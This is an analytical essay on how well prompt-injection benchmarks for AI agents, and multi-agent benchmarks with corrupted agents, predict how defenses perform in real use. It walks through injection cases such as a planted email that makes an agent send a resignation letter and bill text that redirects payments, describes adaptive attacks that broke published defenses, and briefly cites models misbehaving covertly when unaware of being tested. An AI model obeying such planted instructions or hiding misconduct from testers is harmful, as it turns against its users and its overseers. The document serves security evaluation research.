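# Do Scripted Attacks in Agent Benchmarks Predict How Defenses Perform in Real Use?

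## What a benchmark score is asked to predict

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a code shell. Agents read text written by strangers, some of whom include instructions meant for the agent. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test attack on the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. The attacker, a language model that OpenAI had trained to find such weaknesses in its own product, sends the user an email containing instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats its instructions as authoritative, and sends the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

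Researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads, to try to make it act against its user's wishes. This works because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the inbox as a single input. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats this as the latest form of an old computer security problem, the failure to clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data.

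The damage can also spread from one agent to others in a multi-agent system, where two or more agents exchange messages, share state or delegate work to one another. An email assistant might pass its summary of the inbox to a second agent that books travel and a third that pays invoices. If an attacker takes over the assistant, the other two receive bad instructions from inside the system. A corrupted agent is one that an attacker or an experimenter has made malicious.

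A guardrail is a defense that developers add to a model or agent to detect, block or resist attacks. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) sorts guardrails against prompt injection into detection and prevention. Detectors check incoming data and flag whatever looks contaminated. A working detector would have stopped the resignation email before the agent acted on it. Prevention means changing the prompt or retraining the model so that the agent reads the email and still writes the out-of-office reply.

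Researchers usually test a guardrail by building a small simulated workplace, planting malicious text in it and counting how often the agent obeys that text. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a real inbox then uses that count to predict how often attacks would succeed there.

Any such count assumes a threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls, knows and wants, and what resources they have. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe one in *LLMail-Inject*, for a public contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant. Each attacker controlled one email and wanted the assistant to send a particular message to a particular address. The attackers knew how the assistant retrieved mail and which defenses were in place, but not the assistant's standing instructions or the exact name of its email-sending tool. They could not see its replies,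 but the organizers told them after each submission which steps had worked, and there was no penalty for failed attempts. Without that feedback, or with a penalty for each attempt, the same defense could get a quite different score.

### What the numbers count

Most of the vocabulary of scoring appears in Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, a widely used benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, chat, travel and banking software. Its designers pair those tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security test cases, and report three figures:

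- Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks.
- Utility under attack is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes while an attack is present. AgentDojo counts it over the test cases, and only where the attack has no side effects.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that succeed. In AgentDojo that means the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

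An ASR means little unless the reader knows its denominator. AgentDojo calculates it per test case. In a contest like *LLMail-Inject*, it can also be calculated per attempt, so an attacker who fails fifty times and then gets an email sent has a success rate of about 2%. When CAISI tried five malicious tasks 25 times each instead of once, the average ASR rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had independently had a 57% chance of success, the ASR after 25 tries would have been close to 100%. The 80% result suggests that attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and almost always succeed in others, a pattern that an average over single attempts hides.

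ASR should be reported with utility, because a filter that blocked all email would score a perfect 0%. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks against each defense, reports a less extreme case. With no defense, fixed attacks succeeded against the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro in fewer than 10% of test cases. Adding a filter, PIGuard, reduced that figure to 0.0% but also cut benign utility from 89.5% to 54.4%. Reporting only the fixed-attack ASR would leave out both this loss and the generated attacks, which still succeeded in 8.2% of cases with the filter, more often than the fixed attacks had without it.

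### Static and adaptive attacks

The fixed attacks in that comparison are static, meaning that somebody chose them before testing the defense and did not change them in response to it. An attacker revises an adaptive attack using feedback from the particular defense. CAISI measured the difference on an agent running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI staff then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to write attacks for this model, developing them on one set of user tasks and scoring them on another. The best of these succeeded 81% of the time against the same model in the same simulated office.

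Attacks can be more or less adaptive, depending on what the attacker can see and how long they keep trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internals, those who see its output probabilities, and those who see only the text it produces. They give all three a large computing budget, arguing that a defense is not secure if an attacker can break it with a day's work on rented hardware.

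### Resembling real use and forecasting it

Critics often call benchmarks unrealistic, which can mean that they lack ecological validity or predictive validity. Ecological validity is how closely a test's tasks, systems and attackers resemble those of real use. Predictive validity is how well a test score forecasts a later outcome outside the test. The second term comes from psychological testing, where the outcome can be real-life performance, as *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) explains. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) applies it to agents by asking whether the score predicts performance in deployment.

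A benchmark can be realistic without having predictive validity, or the reverse. An eye chart looks nothing like a motorway, but it helps predict who will be able to read the road signs. A simulated inbox may be accurate down to the signature lines and still predict poorly because its attacks are three years old. Readers can judge realism by inspecting the benchmark, but to measure predictive validity, someone has to deploy several defenses, record which attacks get through, and compare that record with the scores.

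A test's resemblance to real use still matters, partly because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehavior. Those experiments concerned a model's own misconduct, not its resistance to injected instructions, so they are a reason to check for the effect in injection tests but don't prove that it occurs there.

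A benchmark score also depends on which situations the test contains. The psychologist Egon Brunswik complained that his colleagues sampled people carefully but hardly sampled situations at all. He also coined the term "ecological validity", though he used it for something narrower, the correlation between a sensory cue and the object behind it. *Keep it real*, a paper on method in cognitive neuroscience, restates his remedy, which is to sample situations so that they reflect how often things occur, and occur together, in the world. A benchmark of planted attacks is also a sample of situations, and its compiler usually took whatever attacks had already been published.

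### Rate, ranking and worst case

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that different conclusions need different assumptions. One might want to draw at least three conclusions about a guardrail from its score.

One is the field rate, the share of real attacks that will succeed against the defense. Sort attacks into types. Let p(t) be the share of real attacks that belong to type t, and s(D, t) the success rate of that type against defense D. Then

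field rate of D = Σ p(t) × s(D, t), summed over all types t.

A benchmark average is the same sum, but weighted by each attack type's share of the benchmark. It can mispredict real use because the success rates differ or because the mix of attacks does. Getting the mix right takes records of real attack traffic, which no benchmark contains. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating benchmarks for agents that look for software vulnerabilities like a consumer price index, with a representative basket that changes as the world does. The idea also applies to attack benchmarks. Just as the wrong basket gives the wrong inflation rate even if every price is correct, the wrong mix of attacks gives the wrong average even if every success rate is correct.

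A benchmark score may also be used to predict which of two defenses will do better in the field. This seems easier than predicting a defense's success rate, and in image recognition it has been. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount what happened when researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, using the original method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. So scores can rank models correctly even when they are wrong about the rates. But photographs do not react to the classifier, and the models' ranking did not change much from one kind of picture to the next. The ranking of guardrails may well change from one kind of attack to the next if developers built only some of them around known attacks.

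The last is the worst case, the result against an attacker who picks the best attack available:

worst case of D = the largest s(D, t) over all types t.

Jia and colleagues take this worst-case view, counting an attacker as successful if at least one attack works. The field rate is an average, so it can't be higher than the worst case.

An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. Suppose every attack is either a template attack, which reuses published wording, or a novel one. Defense A lets through 1% of template attacks and 60% of novel ones. Defense B lets through 10% of template attacks and 20% of novel ones.

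| Attacks faced (invented figures) | Defense A | Defense B | Better defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates only, as in the benchmark | 1% | 10% | A |
| 10% novel | 6.9% | 11% | A |
| 20% novel | 12.8% | 12% | B |
| 50% novel | 30.5% | 15% | B |
| Attacker picks the best type | 60% | 20% | B |

On a benchmark made up of templates, A looks ten times as good as B. B becomes the better defense once novel attacks exceed about 18% of the total (the solution of 1 + 59p = 10 + 10p, where p is the novel share). At 20% novel the two are nearly level, and a test would be unlikely to distinguish them. With 629 independent cases, each rate would have a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the gap between them. Against an attacker free to choose the attack, A is three times as bad as B. The benchmark's 1% and 10% are accurate, but only for templates.

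Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, shows the same kind of gap as defense A, though a smaller one. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues report that its attack success rate was below 5% on earlier benchmarks but 32% on attacks that people wrote by hand for prize money in their contest. The 32% is not the rate in real use either, because the contestants were not a sample of criminals.

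Three complications make the sum harder to use. First, the mix depends on the defense. If A blocks nearly every template, attackers who notice will stop sending templates, the novel share will rise, and A's field rate will move from the top of its column toward the bottom. Second, attack types differ in how much they harm the victim. CAISI's five malicious tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, so an operator who cares about losses should multiply each term by the damage done. Third, an attacker who can match the attack to the individual task will succeed more often than the table suggests. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes count a test case as lost if any attack in a collection succeeds on it. Under that scoring, with one template and one novel attack per case, B would lose between 20% and 30% of cases, depending on how much the two sets of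 failures overlap.

Which forecast matters depends partly on the user. Nasr and colleagues hold that robustness should be judged against the strongest possible attacker, and that seems right for an agent with access to a company's bank account. That test may be little help in choosing between two imperfect filters for a low-stakes product. If a strong enough attacker beats both filters nearly every time, their worst case is the same, but how often attacks succeed in real use may still differ a good deal between them.

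### The precedent from image recognition

Researchers faced this problem earlier with image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but a classifier now gives it the wrong label. The usual way to make one is to use the gradient to find which small change to the pixels would most increase the classifier's error, make that change, and repeat.

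In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for detecting adversarial images and defeated all ten. One method trained the classifier to put altered images in an extra category. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of adversarial examples from an attacker who did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at the defended classifier, they succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion than before. Both results are correct for their own threat models, but only an attacker who knows about the detector tests the worst case.

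A year later Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defenses accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked mainly by obscuring the gradient that standard attacks follow, which left the classifier as fragile as before. Athalye and colleagues found substitutes for the missing gradient and got around six of the seven completely and one partly. One defense randomly resized and padded each image. Its developers' strongest attack had left the classifier 32.8% accurate, and they had dismissed a stronger attack, over many more random choices, as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging over the random choices. The two remaining defenses both relied on training with adversarial examples and met their claims, which were modest.

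Athalye and colleagues concluded that an attacker has to find only one way through a defense, while a defender has to show that there is none. Any measured worst case is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case, because it reflects only the best result the testers achieved with the attacks they thought of.

Developers increasingly took the advice. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defenses whose developers tried adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen recent defenses they selected, although almost all had come with an adaptive evaluation. Often the developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without reworking it for their own. The thirteen were chosen for variety, so the result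 is not a failure rate for the whole field. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), there is still no defense for images that combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

This history is much better evidence about the worst case than about the field rate. The three attack papers are laboratory studies, mostly with full access to the classifier. Someone emailing a stranger's assistant seldom has that access. The papers show what a determined attacker could do to a published defense, but they don't count how often anyone did it.

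Gradient methods that can attack image models in seconds are slow and unreliable against language models, and Nasr and colleagues observe that skilled people routinely outdo them. Without a fast, reliable automatic attack, developers of guardrails went back to testing against fixed lists of old prompts. Nasr and colleagues consider this practice worse than the state of image research a decade earlier. Their own adaptive attacks got past twelve published defenses, most of them more than 90% of the time.

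## How benchmarks for single agents stage and score an attack

Developers usually take their fixed attacks from a benchmark, which also supplies the agent's task, its tools and the scoring rules. One test case from AgentDojo shows how these parts fit together.

### One test case from start to finish

Debenedetti and colleagues build 144 test cases by pairing each of 16 banking tasks with each of 9 attacker goals. In one case, a user asks a banking agent to pay a bill saved as a text file, and an attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's own account.

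The run starts in a simulated bank, a set of software objects holding invented accounts, transactions and files. The agent receives the user's request and descriptions of 11 tools that read or change those objects. Paying the bill takes two calls, one to read the file and one to send the money. The designers recorded the correct calls for every user task, which helps them choose where to plant the attacker's text. It has to be in something that the agent will read during the task and that an outsider could plausibly have written, in this case the bill.

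The planted text comes from a template, a fixed message with a gap for the attacker's goal. AgentDojo's standard template presents the goal as an important message from the user that the model must deal with before the original request. It also addresses the model and the user by name. Against GPT-4o, a version without names succeeded in 45.8% of test cases and a version with both names right succeeded in 47.7%, but getting either name wrong cut the rate to about 23%. An attacker who emails strangers often won't know which model reads the messages, so the standard score reflects attacks by someone fairly well informed.

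When the agent stops, two short programs compare the bank's records from before and after the run. One checks for the payment the user asked for, and the other checks for a transfer to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred fixed checks to a language model judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that researchers can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request to find out whether the agent can carry it out.

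The headline ASR is an average over all the pairs, so it depends on how many cases each suite contributes. AgentDojo had grown from 629 cases to 949 by the time of *Meta-SecAlign* (2025). Judging by the count for each suite in *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), all 320 extra cases went into the office suite, which rose from 38% of the total to 59%. Attack success rates differ a lot between suites. GPT-4o fell for 92% of the attacks in the chat suite, about twice its overall rate. A defense's average can therefore change between versions of AgentDojo even if the defense handles every attack exactly as before.

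### How the other benchmarks differ

InjecAgent, also from 2024, gives the model a prewritten tool output containing the malicious text, as if the agent had just made the call, and records which tool the model calls next. The agent has no task to finish, so there is no utility score. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) cites an early result in which 24% to 47% of these attacks succeeded against GPT-4. When Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) ran the benchmark on GPT-4o in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, the basic attacks succeeded in only 8.3% of cases. The "enhanced" attacks, which were supposed to be stronger, succeeded in 3.8%, probably because they look more obviously malicious.

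Agent Security Bench (ASB) includes some planning. The agent splits the user's request into two subtasks and picks tools for each, but the tools return canned text no matter what the agent passes to them. An attack succeeds if the agent calls an attacker's tool.

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that operate a web browser. It hosts working copies of GitLab, a site for sharing code, and of a forum like Reddit. The attacker is an ordinary user of the site, who can open an issue or write a post but can't change the page layout or anyone else's comments. The 21 attacker goals include deleting the victim's project, making the attacker a co-owner and changing the email address on the victim's account. Each goal is combined with two user tasks and two templates, which makes 84 cases. Although the attacker has little access, the planted text in the main results refers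 to the task that the user has given the agent, which a stranger on a forum would rarely know.

| Benchmark | What the agent works with | What counts as a successful attack | Does the agent carry out the whole task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | One prewritten tool output | The agent calls the attacker's tool | No |
| ASB | Tools with canned outputs | The agent calls the attacker's tool | Only planning and choice of tools |
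| AgentDojo | Simulated apps whose data change | The final data show the attacker's goal met | Yes |
| WASP | Working copies of two websites | The final data show the attacker's goal met; a second score counts diversions | Yes |

An agent can complete a benchmark task without ever seeing the attack. One of WASP's user tasks is to post a specified comment on a GitLab issue. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an agent can do this without reading the issue's description, which contains the malicious text. Under the original scoring, that agent gets the same credit as one that reads the attack and ignores it. In the paper's revised version of the task, which comment to post depends on what the description says. The revision also replaces the issue's title, which was conspicuous and unrelated to the rest of the text.

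### Scoring errors

Bhagwatkar and colleagues audited AgentDojo, ASB and InjecAgent while testing their own defense. They found benchmark errors that inflate attack success scores and others that lower utility scores.

The largest error was in ASB. Its code adds the attacker's tool to the shortlist for each subtask even when the agent did not pick it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues removed this step and let the agent choose from the full set of tools, which still included the attacker's, the ASR against undefended GPT-4o fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. Most of the original figure therefore came from the code adding the attacker's tool rather than from the injected text. ASB's utility score is also flawed. Its tools return the same text whatever the input, so the benchmark can only check whether the agent called the expected ones. Llama 70B sometimes got a perfect score by calling every tool available.

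AgentDojo's bill-paying case has a different fault. The attacker's text replaces the items and amounts on the bill, so an agent that ignores the attacker still can't tell how much to pay, and the benchmark scores it as failing the user's task. In another task, the agent must send a particular person a summary of an article. The check requires exactly one new message in that person's inbox, so an agent that sends the summary and then a second message fails. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues repaired cases of both kinds, undefended GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%. Debenedetti and colleagues meant to exclude runs with side effects caused by the attacker, so part of this is a disagreement about definitions, but the overwritten bill is harder to justify.

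AgentDojo can also undercount attacks. One attack goal in its travel suite requires the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email the user's personal information to the attacker. The attack succeeded in 0% of cases against GPT-4o, although the agent often did one of the two. An attack that only leaks the personal information is scored as a failure, even though it harms the user. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) object to this all-or-nothing scoring in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. They find it in four of the five benchmarks they review and would rather judge the agent's whole course of action.

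### A simple filter and a saturated benchmark

The defense that prompted the audit is a filter in which a second language model reads a tool's output alongside the user's request and rewrites it without anything that looks like an injected instruction before the agent sees it. With GPT-4o as the agent, the filter cut AgentDojo's ASR from 57.69% to 0. Benign utility fell from 83.02% to 74.09%, but utility under attack rose from 50.01% to 69.15%. With the filter, ASR was also 0 on τ-bench, a benchmark for conversational agents to which the researchers had added data-stealing attacks, and 0.3% on InjecAgent's basic attacks.

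The paper's abstract describes this as perfect security on all four benchmarks, which is too strong because on ASB the filter only reduced the ASR from 68.75% to 16.33%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remainder to how ASB scores attacks. Several of the attacker's tools in ASB do something harmless or return harmless-looking text, so the filter leaves them alone, but the benchmark counts any call to them as a successful attack. If they are right, the 16.33% overstates the danger, and correcting the benchmark lowered the ASR more than adding the filter did. An undefended agent has an ASR of 9.25% on the corrected ASB, compared with 16.33% for a defended agent on the original.

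On AgentDojo, the filter had competition. Bhagwatkar and colleagues list three other defenses with published scores below 1%:

- CaMeL, at 0%, turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside content.
- PromptArmor, at 0.47%, uses a language model to find and delete injected instructions.
- MELON, at 0.95%, runs the agent a second time with the user's task hidden and compares what it does.

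A benchmark is saturated when the best defenses all score close to the maximum, as these four do on AgentDojo. Only a handful of test cases separate them. Adding more cases of the same sort wouldn't distinguish them much better, because the 949 pairs reuse about 35 attacker goals and a typical evaluation puts all of those goals in the same template. All four still do better than repeating the user's request after each tool call, a defense with an ASR of 27.82%. But if attacks in real use will look different from AgentDojo's fixed attacks, these scores give little reason to prefer one of the four over another.

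Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried different attacks on two of them, using AgentDojo's chat suite. They started with AgentDojo's own attack, and where it failed they tried seven templates that disguise the instruction as harmless data. Where those failed too, a language model revised the attack over ten rounds with feedback from the defense. A defense failed a test case if any stage succeeded. PromptArmor failed 75.5% of cases and the filter 30%, a gap of about 45 points between defenses that had been within half a point of each other. The researchers designed both the attacks and the filter, which is a reason not to put much weight on the size of that gap, although the 30% counts against their own product. The seven templates accounted for 64 of PromptArmor's 75.5 points, so most of its failures came from static attacks with unfamiliar wording, not from attacks adapted to it.

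### Attacks that fail because the agent does

To succeed, an attacker has to divert the agent from the user's task and then rely on it to finish the attacker's. So

ASR = share of runs diverted × share of diverted runs in which the agent finishes the attacker's task.

WASP reports how often an attack diverts the agent and how often the agent finishes the attacker's task. Evtimov and colleagues measured diversion by having GPT-4o read the agent's log and judge whether the agent had left the user's task. They measured completion with fixed rules that check the state of the website. OpenAI's o1 was the most vulnerable agent they tested. The planted text diverted o1 in 72 of 84 cases (85.7%), but o1 finished the attacker's task in only 14 (16.7%).

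Evtimov and colleagues call this security by incompetence. They reviewed one set of GPT-4o's runs by hand and found that the agent often clicked on something irrelevant, even when its written reasoning showed it was trying to do what the attacker wanted. The agents were not much better at ordinary tasks. With no attack, o1 succeeded at 21% of such tasks on the same two sites, about the same as the 19% of diverted runs in which it finished the attacker's job. WASP's own user tasks, such as adding a thumbs-up or posting one comment, are much easier.

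A defense can look good because the agent is too incompetent to carry out the attack. OpenAI trained GPT-4o-mini to give text returned by tools less authority than the user's instructions. In WASP, when web pages reached this model only as tool output, the attacks diverted it in 53.6% of cases, but it finished none of the attackers' tasks. That result doesn't show that the training worked, because the agent also completed just 29.8% of its users' tasks under attack. Counting every diversion as a success for the attacker is one way to keep incompetence out of the score. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses this stricter rule, and its defense, PRUDENTIA, still blocks every attack in WASP.

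This kind of protection should disappear as agents improve, because an agent uses the same skills to finish an attacker's task as it does to finish a user's. If o1 were diverted just as often but finished 90% of the attackers' tasks it started, its ASR would rise from 16.7% to 77%. AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) also found that more capable models were generally easier to attack.

But newer models may also be harder to divert. Chang and colleagues ran a recent model, GPT-5.6-Luna, on 40 cases from AgentDojo's office suite without any added defense. It completed the user's task in all 40 and the attacker's in none, so incompetence can't explain why the attacks failed. They had picked this model partly because it did so well on these cases, so the result may not hold for every recent model. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) think that many newer models have been trained on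 the common attack templates, including AgentDojo's. That would explain why no attack succeeded on the original 40 cases, and why 7 (17.5%) did after Chang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the cases, making them less familiar.

### Tasks that the agent cannot plan in advance

Paying the bill takes two steps, and the agent can predict both before it opens the file. A defense can exploit this by holding the agent to its original plan. Li and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks force the agent to change its plan along the way. Existing benchmarks also contain very few legitimate instructions from third parties, so a defense loses little by treating every instruction in outside content as an attack. On a real shopping site, a page may tell the agent to log in before paying, and an agent that ignores that instruction can't buy anything.

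AgentDyn has 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life, all of which require replanning and following some outside instruction. They take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.49 in AgentDojo, and use about three applications instead of one or two. The attacker's access is also more realistic, because AgentDyn puts malicious text in an advertising banner, which an outsider could buy, while AgentDojo puts it in the main body of a harmless party's website. Pairing the tasks with attacker goals gives 560 test cases. The default attack is still AgentDojo's standard template.

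The table compares GPT-4o's results on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report the AgentDojo figures and Li and colleagues report the AgentDyn figures, so small differences between the two halves mean little. Spotlighting marks outside text with special delimiters. The ProtectAI detector is a small classifier that flags injections. The tool filter has the model choose its tools before it reads anything from outside.

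| Defense on GPT-4o | AgentDojo: benign utility | AgentDojo: ASR per case | AgentDyn: benign utility | AgentDyn: ASR per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 27.8% | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 71.7% | 41.7% | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| ProtectAI detector | 41.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Tool filter | 73.1% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
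| CaMeL | 53.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last three defenses have low ASRs on AgentDyn mainly because they keep the agent from doing much. The tool filter removes tools that look unnecessary at the start, such as email, but the agent later needs them, perhaps to fetch a login code. CaMeL can't revise its program when a page changes the task. The detector can't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones. Two defenses that are not in the table came closer to a workable balance between security and utility. DRIFT also plans in advance but can approve some changes later, and it held GPT-4o's ASR to 0.83% with a benign utility of 30%. Meta SecAlign, a separate model rather than an addition to GPT-4o, had a benign utility of 55% and an ASR of 9.0%, up from 1.9% on AgentDojo.

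Neither AgentDyn nor AgentDojo is a sample of real work. Every AgentDyn task needs replanning, while hardly any AgentDojo tasks do, and CaMeL's 0% utility on AgentDyn follows almost directly from that design choice. On a workload split evenly between the two kinds of task, CaMeL's benign utility would be about 27%. Nobody has published the proportions in real workloads, and they surely differ between a bookkeeping agent and a shopping agent.

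AgentDyn's attack figures need more caution than its utility figures. Agents kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues told them to carry on without asking. That let them score the tasks but removed a safeguard that a deployed product might keep. Their main comparison uses somewhat older models, and they acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the latest ones. They built AgentDyn chiefly to measure how much utility users lose when defenses are added, and its evidence on that question is convincing.

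Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on defenses and judged that 34 of the proposed defenses can't support tasks in which the user lets outside content decide the next step. Their benchmark, AgentPI, has five kinds of such tasks. The user may name the tool to use next, ask the agent to copy a detail such as an account number from a document, make an action depend on what the agent finds, ask for a calculation on what it finds, or tell it to follow the instructions in a file. Each kind is paired with an attack that exploits its particular dependence on outside content.

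Wang and colleagues tested eight defenses with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. MELON and Progent, which restricts the agent's access to tools with a set of rules, brought the ASR close to zero when the attacker tried to switch the agent to a different tool or abuse the user's permission to follow instructions in a file. Neither did much better than no defense when the attacker altered an account number, faked the fact on which a decision depended or corrupted a calculation. In those attacks the agent makes a call that the user authorized, but with the wrong contents or for the wrong reason, so a check on which tools the agent may use doesn't block it. Progent also cut utility below 30%. Defenses that only change the prompt, such as delimiters, left utility roughly unchanged but hardly reduced the ASR.

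Some of these attacks only loosely fit the term prompt injection. If a user asks an agent to move a picnic indoors if it's going to rain, and someone has planted a false forecast, the agent may do what the user asked and still make the wrong choice. A human assistant could make the same mistake. It seems unfair to blame a guardrail against hidden instructions for missing a false forecast, but a user deciding whether the agent is safe to rely on will care about both hidden instructions and false information.

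The 40 rewritten cases from Chang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Each new attack stays on the user's topic, applies only under a stated condition, and changes what the agent writes or passes to a tool without adding any new action. Against Luna, MELON let through 20% of them, no better than the 17.5% with no added defense. PromptArmor and a small classifier each let through 7.5%, but utility under attack was 90% with PromptArmor and 40% with the classifier. CaMeL let through 2.5%, with a utility of 27.5%. All four defenses had let through none of the original 40 cases. With 40 cases, 2.5% is a single attack, so only the large differences are informative.

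### The case for simple tests

Simple benchmarks have practical advantages, which is why people build them that way. A fixed check on a simulated bank account scores the same outcome the same way every time and can't be persuaded to change the result, and no real money is at risk. Researchers can also run many systems under identical conditions, as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) does with 13 models from six providers on all four AgentDojo suites. Evtimov and colleagues complain that many of the benchmarks large developers use before releasing a model are private, so outsiders can't track or reproduce attack success rates. When a test is public, even a crude one, other people can find its mistakes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could repair AgentDojo and ASB because they had the code. They advise against using scores from InjecAgent or the original ASB but recommend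 their corrected AgentDojo.

Debenedetti and colleagues argued in 2024 that a static set of attacks is unsatisfactory for testing defenses, so they designed AgentDojo to let others add attacks, defenses and tasks. A new attack is a short function that takes the attacker's goal and returns the text to plant. Much of the trouble with benchmark results comes from researchers who run only the supplied template. CAISI's staff went further and ran much stronger attacks in AgentDojo's own simulated office.

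## How multi-agent benchmarks plant a corrupted agent

In most multi-agent benchmarks, the experimenters make some of the agents malicious before the run begins, then measure how much damage those agents do to the others. This skips a step found in single-agent benchmarks, where the attacker's text can do harm only if the agent follows it.

### The usual recipe

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, used a version of this test that the developers of two later defenses adopted. It goes roughly like this:

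1. Choose a communication graph, which determines which agents read each other's messages. In a chain, messages pass along a line. In a tree, they pass along branches. In a star, one central agent exchanges messages with all the others, which can't contact each other. A random graph links agents by chance.
2. Give every agent the same quiz question. Common sources are CSQA (multiple-choice questions about common sense), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).
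3. Corrupt some of the agents, by giving them a system prompt that tells them to spread a wrong answer, false records in their memory, or a poisoned tool.
4. Let each agent answer, read its neighbors' answers and answer again, usually for three rounds.
5. Count the agents that end up wrong or doing what the attacker wants. Researchers often also take a majority vote and check whether the group got the question right.

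These papers call the malicious system prompt a "prompt injection", although the experimenters, not an outsider, write it directly into the agent's configuration. The tool attacks come from InjecAgent, a benchmark of prewritten tool outputs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues kept only the cases that had failed against GPT-4o-mini.

The ASR in these tests is the share of agents, not runs, that behave maliciously or incorrectly. It evidently excludes the planted agents, since some defended systems score below 1% with three corrupted agents still in them.

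This ASR counts every wrong answer, whatever caused it. On CSQA, with GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain, 29.1% of agents were wrong before the discussion started. After three rounds with the attackers, 45.9% were wrong without the G-Safeguard defense and 27.5% with it. The attack therefore added about 17 points, and the defense removed all of them. On GSM8K, 14.2% of GPT-4o agents in a chain were wrong before the discussion and 10.8% afterwards, with the attackers present and no defense. The ASR in that case is 10.8%, even though the attack seems to have achieved nothing.

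### A vote of eight

The majority vote is a further complication because the number of corrupted agents determines much of the result in advance. Suppose eight agents vote on a question with two possible answers. Each honest agent has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. Corrupted agents always vote for the wrong answer, and a coin toss breaks ties.

| Corrupted agents among the eight | Chance that the group answers correctly |
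|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 0% |

In this example, the group's accuracy falls from 97% to 53% only because the experimenters replaced three voters, and no voter persuades another. In real discussions, agents also persuade each other, sometimes to a large extent. When DeepSeek-V3 agents were connected in a star network, the share of wrong agents on CSQA rose from 24.7% to 74.4% in three rounds.

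By the same arithmetic, a defense that knows how many agents to remove looks better than it is. If it removes three of the eight and all three are corrupted, the five remaining honest agents are right 94% of the time. If it catches two of the three and removes one honest agent by mistake, accuracy is still 82%. If it catches only one, about as many as random picking would catch, accuracy is 51%, which is no better than with no defense.

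### Three defenses that look for the odd one out

G-Safeguard analyzes the whole conversation after each round. A small language model turns every message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The defense then builds a graph with agents as nodes and messages as links, and processes it with a graph neural network, which updates its description of each node using the node's neighbors. The network outputs a probability that each agent is under attack. G-Safeguard then cuts the outgoing links of suspected agents so that no other agent reads their messages in the next round.

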